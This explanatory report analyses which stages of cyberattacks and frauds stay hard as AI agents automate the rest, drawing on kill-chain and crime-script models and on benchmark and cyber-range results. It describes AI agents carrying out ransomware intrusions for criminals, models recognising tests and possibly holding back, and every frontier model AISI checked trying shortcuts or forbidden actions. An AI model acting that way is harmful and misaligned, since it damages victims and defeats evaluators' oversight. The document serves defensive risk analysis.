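# Which steps of harmful projects stay hard when AI agents automate the rest

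## Stages, agents and the evidence available

A cyberattack, fraud or weapons project takes several steps, and an offender who fails at one often gets nothing from the others. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to take many actions in sequence with little human direction, have made some of these steps easy. Other steps still depend on a skilled person or on a service that someone else runs, and anyone deciding where to put safeguards needs to know which ones.

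A ransomware attack from late June 2026 illustrates how people and agents can divide the work. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that an agent got into one system, stole credentials, moved on to the database server that was its real target, encrypted the data and left the ransom note. It ran more than 600 pieces of attack code, and when one failed, it replaced it with a corrected version within 31 seconds. But Michael Clark of Sysdig, the security company that investigated, said a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent also logged in to the database with credentials that did not come from the victim's own systems, so somebody had probably obtained them in an earlier break-in.

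The agent's documented work ended with the ransom note. The attacker seems to have prepared badly for the later stage of collecting the money. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thought the operation looked unskilled. Nobody had stored the decryption keys, so a victim who paid would have had little hope of recovering the data.

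The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware divided the work differently. Markovic's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that its members broke in and released the ransomware themselves, but gave agents logins, targets and objectives and let them work through victims' networks. In both cases people picked the victim. In the cyber operations that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, people also set the targets and reviewed the theft of data. People may keep a stage because agents do it badly, but also because a mistake there would have serious consequences or because they don't trust a machine with the decision, so their involvement doesn't prove that agents can't do it.

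### Dividing a project into stages

The usual way to divide a cyberattack into stages comes from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) adapted the idea from US military doctrine, which treats finding, tracking and striking a target as a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole. In their version, the chain consists of the intruder's steps, divided into seven stages, and the defender tries to interrupt it.

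| Stage | What the attacker does | A defence that Hutchins and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies and selects targets | Analysing visits to the organisation's website |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target, for instance by email | A vigilant user |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw or by deceiving a person | Patching the flaw |
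| Installation | Secures lasting access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing the compromised machine | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves to other machines | Audit logs |

The last row covers many activities, including lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. Lateral movement has no stage of its own, although it made up much of what the agents did for the Aur0ra group.

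Hutchins and colleagues saw the chain as hopeful for defenders, because an intruder must get through every stage and a single successful block defeats the attempt. Persistent intruders come back, but they reuse things the defenders have seen before. In the paper's example, one group tries three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit in the package. In March the group returns with new packaging and a new delivery route but the same exploit, which the defenders now recognize.

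The argument assumes that intruders re-use tools and servers because building new ones for every attempt would be uneconomical. If agents can rebuild the tools cheaply, defenders will find less to recognise. The paper's description of command and control is also outdated. It has intruders with "hands on the keyboard" because the malware of the time needed a person to direct it, but an agent can now do much of that directing.

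For finer detail, investigators use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and describes as grounded in real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue separates tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, from techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. In October 2026, the part that covers ordinary company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Studies from before April count 14 tactics, because MITRE split one in two that month. The shared labels let companies that investigate different intrusions compare their findings. However, ATT&CK has no difficulty ratings, and a technique may be common because it is easy.

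Both schemes follow the attacker through a computer network and stop once the attacker has achieved their goal there, but an extortionist still has to get paid. The crime script, a tool from criminology, is more suitable for this part. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) borrows the idea of a script from cognitive science and applies it to crime. The standard example in cognitive science is a restaurant visit, where people know that they will sit down, order, eat and pay, roughly in that order. Cornish's script for professional car theft continues after the theft with concealing, disguising, marketing and disposing of the car.

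Writing out the whole script reveals stages that the people fighting the crime tend to neglect. Cornish noted that police may pay attention to how thieves disguise cars, because this helps with detection, but collect less of the information that would help prevent thefts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing has set out his script for joyriding as a table with preventive measures beside each stage, including an attendant or barrier at the car park exit and, for the aftermath, surveillance of the places where joyriders dump cars. A fraud can be scripted in the same way, from finding a victim to the cash-out, when the offender turns stolen data, access or a deceived victim's payment into money they can spend.

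Cornish was more cautious than Hutchins and colleagues about what blocking a single stage achieves. He wrote that scripts are not fixed sequences of scenes. Offenders work in a hostile environment, and experienced ones have alternatives ready for the obstacles they expect. They can drop a scene, reorder the scenes or switch to another plan. Criminologists use the term displacement when offenders respond to a blocked route by changing their method, target or supplier. Blocking a stage may therefore stop an attempt without stopping the project. Hutchins and colleagues also expect the intruder to return, but on Cornish's view a defender has to ask what the offender will do next before claiming success.

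He also insisted on being specific about the crime. Stealing a car to race it and stealing one to export it start in similar ways but then require different steps. An extortionist and a spy may use the same methods inside a network, but only the extortionist needs to cash out. The question of which stage of a cyberattack is hardest therefore has no single answer.

### Scaffolding, bottlenecks and chokepoints

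Agents differ in how long they can work before they need a person. Anthropic describes an espionage campaign in which its AI model, Claude, returned to its human operator at various points for review and further direction. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a plan and links its actions together, kept the AI working between those points. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this campaign with other misuse of Claude. The campaign used about as many techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK framework as dozens of actors that the paper rates as medium-risk. According to the paper, the campaign differed in how the attackers linked the techniques together, which had no entry in the version of ATT&CK used for the comparison. MITRE's October release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI.

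Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than with the other means they have. For a novice who already has a search engine and a helpful friend, only the gain beyond what those provide counts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes uplift in capability, which lets more people attempt sophisticated attacks, from uplift in throughput, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. The same stage may stop a beginner altogether but take an expert only an afternoon, so removing it would increase the beginner's capability and the expert's throughput.

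A project's bottleneck is the stage that most limits how often, how fast or how well the project succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues use the word for a stage that poses significant hurdles for the attacker and so gives the defender a better opportunity to disrupt the attack. But a stage that is hard for the attacker does not always give the defender that opportunity. A chokepoint is a stage at which a few outside parties, such as banks or suppliers, can block many projects at once, and not every bottleneck is a chokepoint.

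According to earlier research cited by Rodriguez and colleagues, an expert could take months to find a software flaw that nobody else knows about. This made the search a natural bottleneck for any attack that depended on such a flaw. But the expert can work on a private computer with a lawfully bought copy of the program, and no bank handles a payment or supplier receives a suspicious order. The software's maker may happen to fix the flaw in the meantime, but it cannot refuse service to a searcher it does not know about. If the searcher uses an AI model that a company hosts, that company has a chance to notice. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, removes even that chance.

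A step can also be easy for the offender and still give an outsider a chance to stop it. A fraudster with a money mule, someone whose account receives and forwards stolen money, may find the cash-out quick and easy, but the money still passes through a bank that could stop it. How hard a step is for the offender and whether an outsider can stop it therefore need separate evidence.

### Kinds of evidence and their blind spots

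Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks using detailed reconstructions and timelines of past breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases, though they concede that such costs are subjective and depend on context. Past cases also reflect what was costly for people, so finding out what is costly for agents requires testing them or watching them in use.

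The simplest test is the capture-the-flag test, a security puzzle in which finding a hidden string proves that the solver exploited a weakness. It isolates one skill, gives a clear result, and is easy to repeat with each new model. But the puzzle's author has made sure that there is a weakness to find, while an intruder in a real network may search for days where there is none. Solutions to published puzzles can also end up in a model's training data, so Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 puzzles that were not public. They also point out that a defender cannot tell what to buy or change from a model's high score at, say, taking apart an unfamiliar program.

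A cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent can safely attempt a whole multi-stage attack, comes closer to a real intrusion. It can show whether an agent that manages each stage separately can also get from one to the next. Ranges generally lack real defenders, who might notice an odd login, phone the employee concerned and disconnect the machine. An agent whose activity is easy to detect may therefore do well on a range but badly against a company that monitors its network closely. Rodriguez and colleagues want tests to include noisy data, limited information and adversarial defences, but simulated defences react only in the ways their designers thought of.

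Both kinds of test have a newer problem. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The lack of defenders in a test makes an agent look more dangerous than it would be in practice, while a model that holds back in a test looks less dangerous than it is. These two errors may not cancel out.

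An uplift trial gives some people AI help, withholds it from others and compares their results. This is the most direct measure of what AI adds, but no responsible trial can let participants complete a harmful project, so they work on a harmless substitute or on part of the task. Trial results also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A trial that spent that year on recruitment, testing and publication would have measured help from models that could reliably handle tasks at most a third as long. A finding of large uplift from an old model is still a reason for concern, but a finding of little uplift is much weaker evidence about later models.

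Threat intelligence reports, in which companies and agencies describe malicious activity they have observed, are valuable because they cover real offenders with real victims, but they include only what the publisher can see. In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of its own model, Claude. In the Aur0ra case, according to Sophos, the security company whose findings Markovic reports, the group at first relied almost exclusively on Anthropic's models and added other developers' models later, as it moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions. Any one developer would therefore have seen only part of the operation, and which part would have depended on when the group was using its models.

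Publishers then choose what to disclose. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, a subset selected because the company knew enough about them to categorize their techniques. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk they measured. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Bengio and colleagues, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, note that much of the relevant data is classified where states are involved.

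Several reports may also come from one discovery. Two other security companies, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, published analyses of Aur0ra, but Markovic notes that both apparently drew on the same exposed directory of files, so they don't count as two independent confirmations.

The gaps in these reports are systematic, and they matter most for the final stages of a project. A model's developer can see an offender asking for help with an intrusion, but not the ransom payment or the transfers that follow. A bank sees the transfers but doesn't know about the intrusion. If developers' reports rarely mention agents at the cash-out, that may be because agents are of little use there or because developers can't see that stage.

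## How the limit moves when one stage becomes cheap

A stage can hold a project back because it takes too long, often fails, or can handle only so many cases. These limits affect the project in different ways, so an agent that makes one stage almost effortless may transform one project and do very little for another.

### Time

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents can do 90 hours of that work 20 times faster. The 90 hours shrink to 4.5, the other ten stay as they were, and the project now takes 14.5 hours. It runs about 6.9 times faster, a long way short of 20. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in the 1960s about the gains from adding processors to a computer. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is the factor by which it speeds up, the speed-up of the whole project is

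S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.9, S never exceeds 10, however fast the agents become, because the remaining ten hours don't shrink.

Those ten hours were a tenth of the original project and are more than two thirds of the automated one. Halving them would save an offender five more hours, while making the agents' share instantaneous would save 4.5. A check that adds ten hours to the slow stage would lengthen the automated project by 69%, compared with 10% for the original.

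The law applies to a single project whose steps follow one another. If the ten hours are spent waiting, for instance for a victim to reply, the offender can start other projects meanwhile. Each still takes 14.5 hours, but many can run at the same time. If the ten hours are a skilled person's work, the projects have to queue for that person, whose working hours limit how many can be finished.

### Chance

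Suppose a project has four stages. If all earlier stages have worked, each of the first three succeeds with probability 0.9 and the last with probability 0.2. The chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.15. An agent that never fails at the three easy stages raises this only to 0.2. Doubling the chance of success at the hard stage instead raises it to about 0.29.

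Halving the probability of success at any stage halves the project's overall chance of success. Cutting an easy stage from 0.9 to 0.45 therefore helps the defender as much as cutting the hard one from 0.2 to 0.1. The offender gains most by improving the bottleneck, but the defender should target the stage where halving the probability takes the fewest resources.

Economists have studied this kind of product since *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) described production in which a mistake at any task can ruin the result. O-rings were the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer gives each worker a quality q, the average share of the finished good's full value that survives that worker's task, and makes output proportional to all the q's multiplied together. In this model, two mediocre workers cannot replace one good worker at the same task.

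A good worker is therefore worth most where all the other workers are good too. In the four-stage example, adding 0.1 to the hard stage's chance of success raises the whole project's chance by 0.07 when the easy stages sometimes fail, and by 0.1 when they never do. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor applied this to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps still done by humans become more valuable. Applied to crime, this would predict that offenders pay more for people who can do the stage that agents can't.

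Kremer also considers work done in sequence, where a late mistake destroys the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By the same reasoning, an offender would keep the most reliable people for the end. That argument is weaker if agents can do the early stages at almost no cost, because an offender who fails at the end loses almost nothing and can start again.

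### Repeated attempts

A firm in Kremer's model can't replace quality with quantity within one run of a process, but it can repeat the whole process as often as it likes. Repetition may be the main benefit of agents to an offender. If each try independently succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Even the unimproved project, at 0.15 a try, reaches about 0.79. So an agent that is no better than a person at the easy stages, but cheap enough to allow ten tries, raises the chance of success far more than an agent that does those stages flawlessly but gets only one try.

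All this assumes the tries are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Suppose the chance is 0.2 because one company in five lacks a certain defence, and the defence stops every attempt. Ten tries at the same company then all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 0.2. Trying ten companies picked at random brings it back to 0.89. If all ten rely on the same bank or email provider for that defence, the chance falls to 0.2 again.

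Most real cases probably fall between attempts that succeed or fail independently and attempts that all succeed or fail together. Suppose a shared defence has a 0.5 chance of blocking every attempt, and each attempt otherwise has an independent 0.4 chance of success. One attempt then has a 0.2 chance of success, and ten have about a 0.5 chance of at least one success. Easy repetition therefore helps offenders least at chokepoints, where one defence can stop every attempt.

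Attempts can also affect one another. A failed attempt may alert the defender and make the next one less likely to succeed. The offender may also learn from the failure, as the ransomware agent did when it corrected its broken code, and have better odds on later attempts.

### Capacity

Suppose the three stages of a fraud can handle 50, 20 and 5 cases a week. The fraud completes five cases a week, because output equals the smallest capacity. If an agent raises the first stage's capacity from 50 to 5,000, output stays at five and the extra cases wait in a queue. If the last stage's capacity rises from 5 to 30 instead, output rises to 20 and the middle stage becomes the bottleneck. A gang with a fixed number of money mules faces this kind of limit.

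A surplus at the early stages still lets an offender choose more profitable victims. An offender with 5,000 possible victims and the capacity to target only five can choose the five richest. The number of crimes stays the same while the losses grow, so a count of cases would not reveal the change.

### Neighbouring stages

So far, each stage's speed, chance of success or capacity has not depended on the stages next to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) drops that simplification. It models a firm that needs every step of a process and can give each one to a person or to AI. The AI may do several steps in a row before a person checks the result. Checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only wrote it or also did the analysis behind it, so a longer run of AI steps needs no extra checking, though the firm must tolerate more failures. Handing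 a middle step back to a person splits the run in two and adds another check, so the firm may leave that step to AI even if a person would do it better.

In this model, the gains come in jumps. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes all ten about 90% of the time, and handing them all over may suddenly become worthwhile.

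Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in lawful work. In documented business processes and in data on American occupations, the steps that people give to AI sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours go to AI are also more likely to go to AI themselves. Nobody has shown the same for crime, and a criminal may tolerate errors that a firm would not. If the pattern does carry over, a hard stage in the middle of a project hinders the offender beyond the time it takes, because it interrupts an otherwise automatic run.

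### Two estimates of one attack chain

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to put real numbers into these formulas for nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of offenders, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For one kind of ransomware attack on small businesses, by offenders with no useful AI, they assume ten groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success, which comes to roughly $102 million a year.

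The 0.064 is the product of the estimated success probabilities of nine stages, from entry to encryption. The least certain is getting malicious code to run, at 0.5, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 0.9. The figure excludes getting the victim to pay, which is the hardest step on these numbers because the team estimates that it happens in only 30% of technically successful attacks.

To estimate AI's effect, the team asked nine human experts about this ransomware scenario and had a language model play five experts for all the scenarios. For offenders with the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely value for entry rose from 0.60 to 0.66. For an AI able to solve the hardest tasks in the team's two benchmarks, it rose to 0.77. Payment stayed close to 0.30. Attempts per group rose only from 200 to about 215 with the first AI and 250 with the second, and attempts were not the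 main source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts' reasons for the small rise in attempts included the risk of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure, which is a capacity limit.

The flat estimate for payment is weak evidence that agents don't help with extortion. Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for negotiation, so they used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tests, which they admit is a poor fit. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

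A later paper shows the danger of moving such figures to a new setting. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common capability levels at which AI companies would have to strengthen their safeguards. For an example in which an attacker takes over a company's network, they borrowed the probabilities of seven of the uncertain ransomware stages and multiplied them to get 0.084. This is higher than 0.064 because they left out two stages, exploring the network and keeping control of the compromised machines. They also had results from a cyber range, where an AI model completed the whole attack in six of ten runs, or 0.60. They describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and call the sevenfold gap an open modelling question.

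| | Stages multiplied: 0.084 | Whole attack tested: 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group without useful AI | Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 |
| Target | A small business with ordinary defences | A simulated company network |
| Way in | The attacker must exploit a flaw, with a chance of 0.60 | The test provides a fixed route |
| Aim | Steal and encrypt data for ransom | Take over the network |
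| Basis | Researchers' estimates, which an expert reviewed | Six complete runs out of ten |

Chance alone can't explain the gap. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.26 to 0.88, and even 0.26 is three times 0.084. Uncertainty about the two stages that matter most on the range doesn't explain it either. When Anterola and colleagues varied the values for lateral movement and data removal within plausible limits, the product moved only between 0.05 and 0.12.

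The gap narrows further when both figures assume the use of AI and leave out entry. With the simulated experts' most likely values for offenders who have AI, the same seven stages multiply to about 0.15 for the AI of late 2025 and 0.19 for the stronger AI. Leaving out entry, which the range provides, raises these to about 0.22 and 0.24. The calculation is rough, because multiplying the most likely values of several skewed estimates doesn't give the most likely total. But it suggests that the original comparison was between criminals without AI and an AI agent that had been given entry.

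Defenders probably account for part of the remaining difference. The small business in the stage estimates has antivirus software, backups and perhaps someone watching for alerts, while ranges generally lack people who respond to an intrusion. An agent on a range can also retry a failed step within the same run. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million. They saw no sign of the gains levelling off, so the 0.60 applies to one particular token budget.

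Multiplying the stage probabilities can also give the wrong success rate. The product is exact if each probability is the chance of passing that stage for attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. It is too low if each probability is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose half of all companies are weak, so that each of three stages succeeds with probability 0.9, and half are strong, so that each succeeds with probability 0.1. The average at every stage is 0.5, so multiplying the three averages gives 0.125. The true success rate is about 0.37, because almost everyone who gets past the first stage is attacking a weak company. Murray and colleagues asked for the probability of passing each stage given success at the one before, but much of their data consists of separate averages for separate defences. Anterola and colleagues say they neglect the correlation between stages.

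The chance that a gang with a capable agent succeeds against a defended company probably lies between these two numbers. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless use 0.60 for attacks on large companies when they add up the harm from AI. For the same attacks without AI, they chose 0.50 so that all their categories would add up to an estimated $500 billion in yearly global losses. Stage models are more useful for working out which stage a new ability would affect than for predicting how often attacks succeed.

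### Offenders who change the chain

In these models an attack fails if any required stage fails, but offenders can change which stages are required. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data and now increasingly only steals it. Removing encryption from the seven-stage product raises the modelled success rate only from 0.084 to about 0.10. Treating encryption as required would cause a larger error in judging backups. Backups that make encryption pointless would sharply reduce the modelled success rate, but they would do little against a group that threatens to publish stolen data.

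Offenders may also have several routes through one stage. For example, one route might work with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2. An offender who can try both independently completes the stage with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. With time for only one, the probability is at most 0.3. In both cases, if a defender closes the better route, the offender can switch to the other and still has a 0.2 chance. A model with a single chain of fixed stages leaves out this displacement, so if it contained only the better route, it would show the project as impossible once that route was closed.

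A gang may also be able to buy a stage instead of carrying it out itself. Initial access brokers break into companies and sell the stolen logins to other criminals. A gang that buys a working login pays for entry instead of relying on a 0.60 chance of getting in, which raises the product of the seven stage probabilities to about 0.14. Entry then depends on the gang's budget and on how many logins the brokers can supply. The ransomware model already treats preparation as certain to succeed, partly because gangs can rent the malicious software from a specialist service.

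Murray and colleagues modelled a broker separately and found it awkward, because the broker's work ends when the logins go on sale and most of the damage comes later. They had to approximate what the buyers did, and they suggest linking the broker's model to the buyers' models in future. Without that link, a model can completely miss gains from AI. For example, an agent that helps brokers steal more logins would also help gangs that use no AI themselves, but a model of only the gangs' own stages would not show why they had become more successful.

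## What tests show about each stage of an attack

Developers who test AI models for hacking ability have focused mostly on whether the models can exploit software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead estimated which stages of an attack had cost attackers most, then looked for tests of those stages.

### Pricing the stages

The first of their framework's four steps is to collect typical attacks. The team reviewed more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries, along with Google's records of past incidents. People had used AI to read up on known flaws, invent company profiles and pick out sensitive documents from large collections. The team then chose seven kinds of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing (deceiving people with fake messages), malicious software such as ransomware, flooding a service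 with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and the use of flaws unknown to the software's maker.

The second step is to find the expensive stages. Mandiant's breach records provided a first list, which for phishing consisted of researching the target, preparing the malicious content and delivering it. Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them, then estimated the cost of 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage program, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each stage, they estimated the working days and expenses that a Google expert of median skill would need without AI. The team converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

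| Stage | Average share of the attack's cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

By this definition an attack has two or three bottlenecks on average, so "bottleneck" is broader here than when it means the one stage that limits a project most. Some of the figures also depend heavily on a single attack. For example, the average cost of actions on objectives is $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it. The experts estimated the costs of attacks chosen for their exceptional impact, several of them carried out by governments, and a gang that extorts small businesses may spend its money quite differently.

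Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI could let many more groups carry out attacks by reducing the time and expertise needed for the hardest stages. Only well-resourced groups used to have enough of both to find unknown flaws, turn them into working attacks and deceive carefully chosen people. The team therefore proposes tracking a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track the price of a basket of groceries to measure inflation. A model that can do one of the hard stages deserves attention even if its overall test scores look modest, while automating a stage that was already easy changes little.

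The averages in the table suggest that the cost of an attack would collapse only if several stages became cheaper. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If reconnaissance were also free, the attack would cost 45% as much. These figures assume a group that could already pay for every stage. Cheap help with a single stage could make an attack possible for a beginner who had been stopped by that stage.

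The third step is to choose tests for the expensive stages, and the fourth is to run them and estimate how much the model would save an attacker. The team gave 50 unpublished puzzles from the company Pattern Labs to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from around the start of 2025. The model could issue up to 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11 of the 50, according to the latest version of the paper (the first version has 12). These were six of the ten easiest puzzles and five of the other 40.

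The model solved 40% of the puzzles about avoiding detection, 30% of those about developing malicious software, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. If the four groups don't overlap, the last two rates each represent one solved puzzle. The model often failed because it made small errors in commands, which make a long sequence fail, or because it repeated slight variations of a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues suspected that it did better at avoiding detection because those puzzles needed fewer perfectly typed commands in a row. They concluded that AI at that time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale. The tests measured success rates, not costs, so the last step in the framework, estimating how much money a solved puzzle would save an attacker, still relied on judgement.

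### Capture-the-flag scores since early 2025

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, now runs single-skill tests in the same three areas as the puzzles it supplied to Google: exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model, released in September 2026, succeeded on every attempt in exploitation and network attack, but on only 52% of attempts in evasion. The tests aren't the same 50 puzzles, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. Still, exploitation was the weakest skill of the model from early 2025 and is now one of the strongest, while evasion has gone from the best result to the worst.

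Other capture-the-flag scores rose just as steeply over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, sorts its security tasks by the experience a person would need. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety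 Institute*.

Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite capture-the-flag contests. In one of the hardest contests of the year, it came 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. It finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world.

These scores come from different puzzles, so they can't be joined into one curve. AISI has tried to build a consistent measure by estimating how long each of its tasks would take an expert and finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, adds results for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both did much better than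 the faster trend predicted.

By then the measure was becoming unreliable. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could not tell at what length the model would begin to fail. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, and without that limit success rates were too high to calculate a length. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

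Researchers call a test saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart or measure further progress. Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench from their proposed safety thresholds as saturated, because scores had reached about 93%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench for the same reason.

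A saturated test is good evidence that a model has the skill in puzzles, where a weakness certainly exists and nobody is resisting the attack. Even if agents solve every exploitation puzzle, exploitation could still be the hardest stage of an attack on a well-maintained network. Saturation also doesn't mean that progress has stopped, because a perfect score can't rise as models improve.

ExploitBench, one of the newer tests, measures whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated this, because the flaws are public and the model could have seen them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff.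 On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the published scores by the company noze. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, since the original test gives partial credit and counts the best of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success.

In the same review, Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test that OpenAI adopted, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 22.0%. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models it had released for cyber tasks, at least equal to the earlier Mythos 5 across its internal tests. The leading companies are therefore fairly close, and their models still fail more than half of the ExploitGym tasks.

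A score may also overstate the skill that a puzzle was written to measure if the model solved the puzzle by a shortcut. AISI gives each task rules and an intended route to the hidden string, but all five models that it checked for cheating, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Bengio and colleagues list the exploiting of loopholes as one reason why testing before release has become less reliable. However, an intruder has no reason to follow the puzzle author's route, and readiness to look for another way in is useful in an attack.

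### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether agents can combine these skills. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery. Folkerts and colleagues first published results from the ranges in 2026. The table shows the results for "The Last Ones" that Anterola and colleagues collected and AISI later updated. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, except GPT-4o, whose average is from attempts limited to 10 million.

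| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
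| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | | | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI originally reported two complete attempts for GPT-5.5, and AISI later reported three. The difference means little with so few attempts. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The evidence that models have gone from no completions to some is stronger, because two companies' models did so within weeks of each other. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes AISI's view that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

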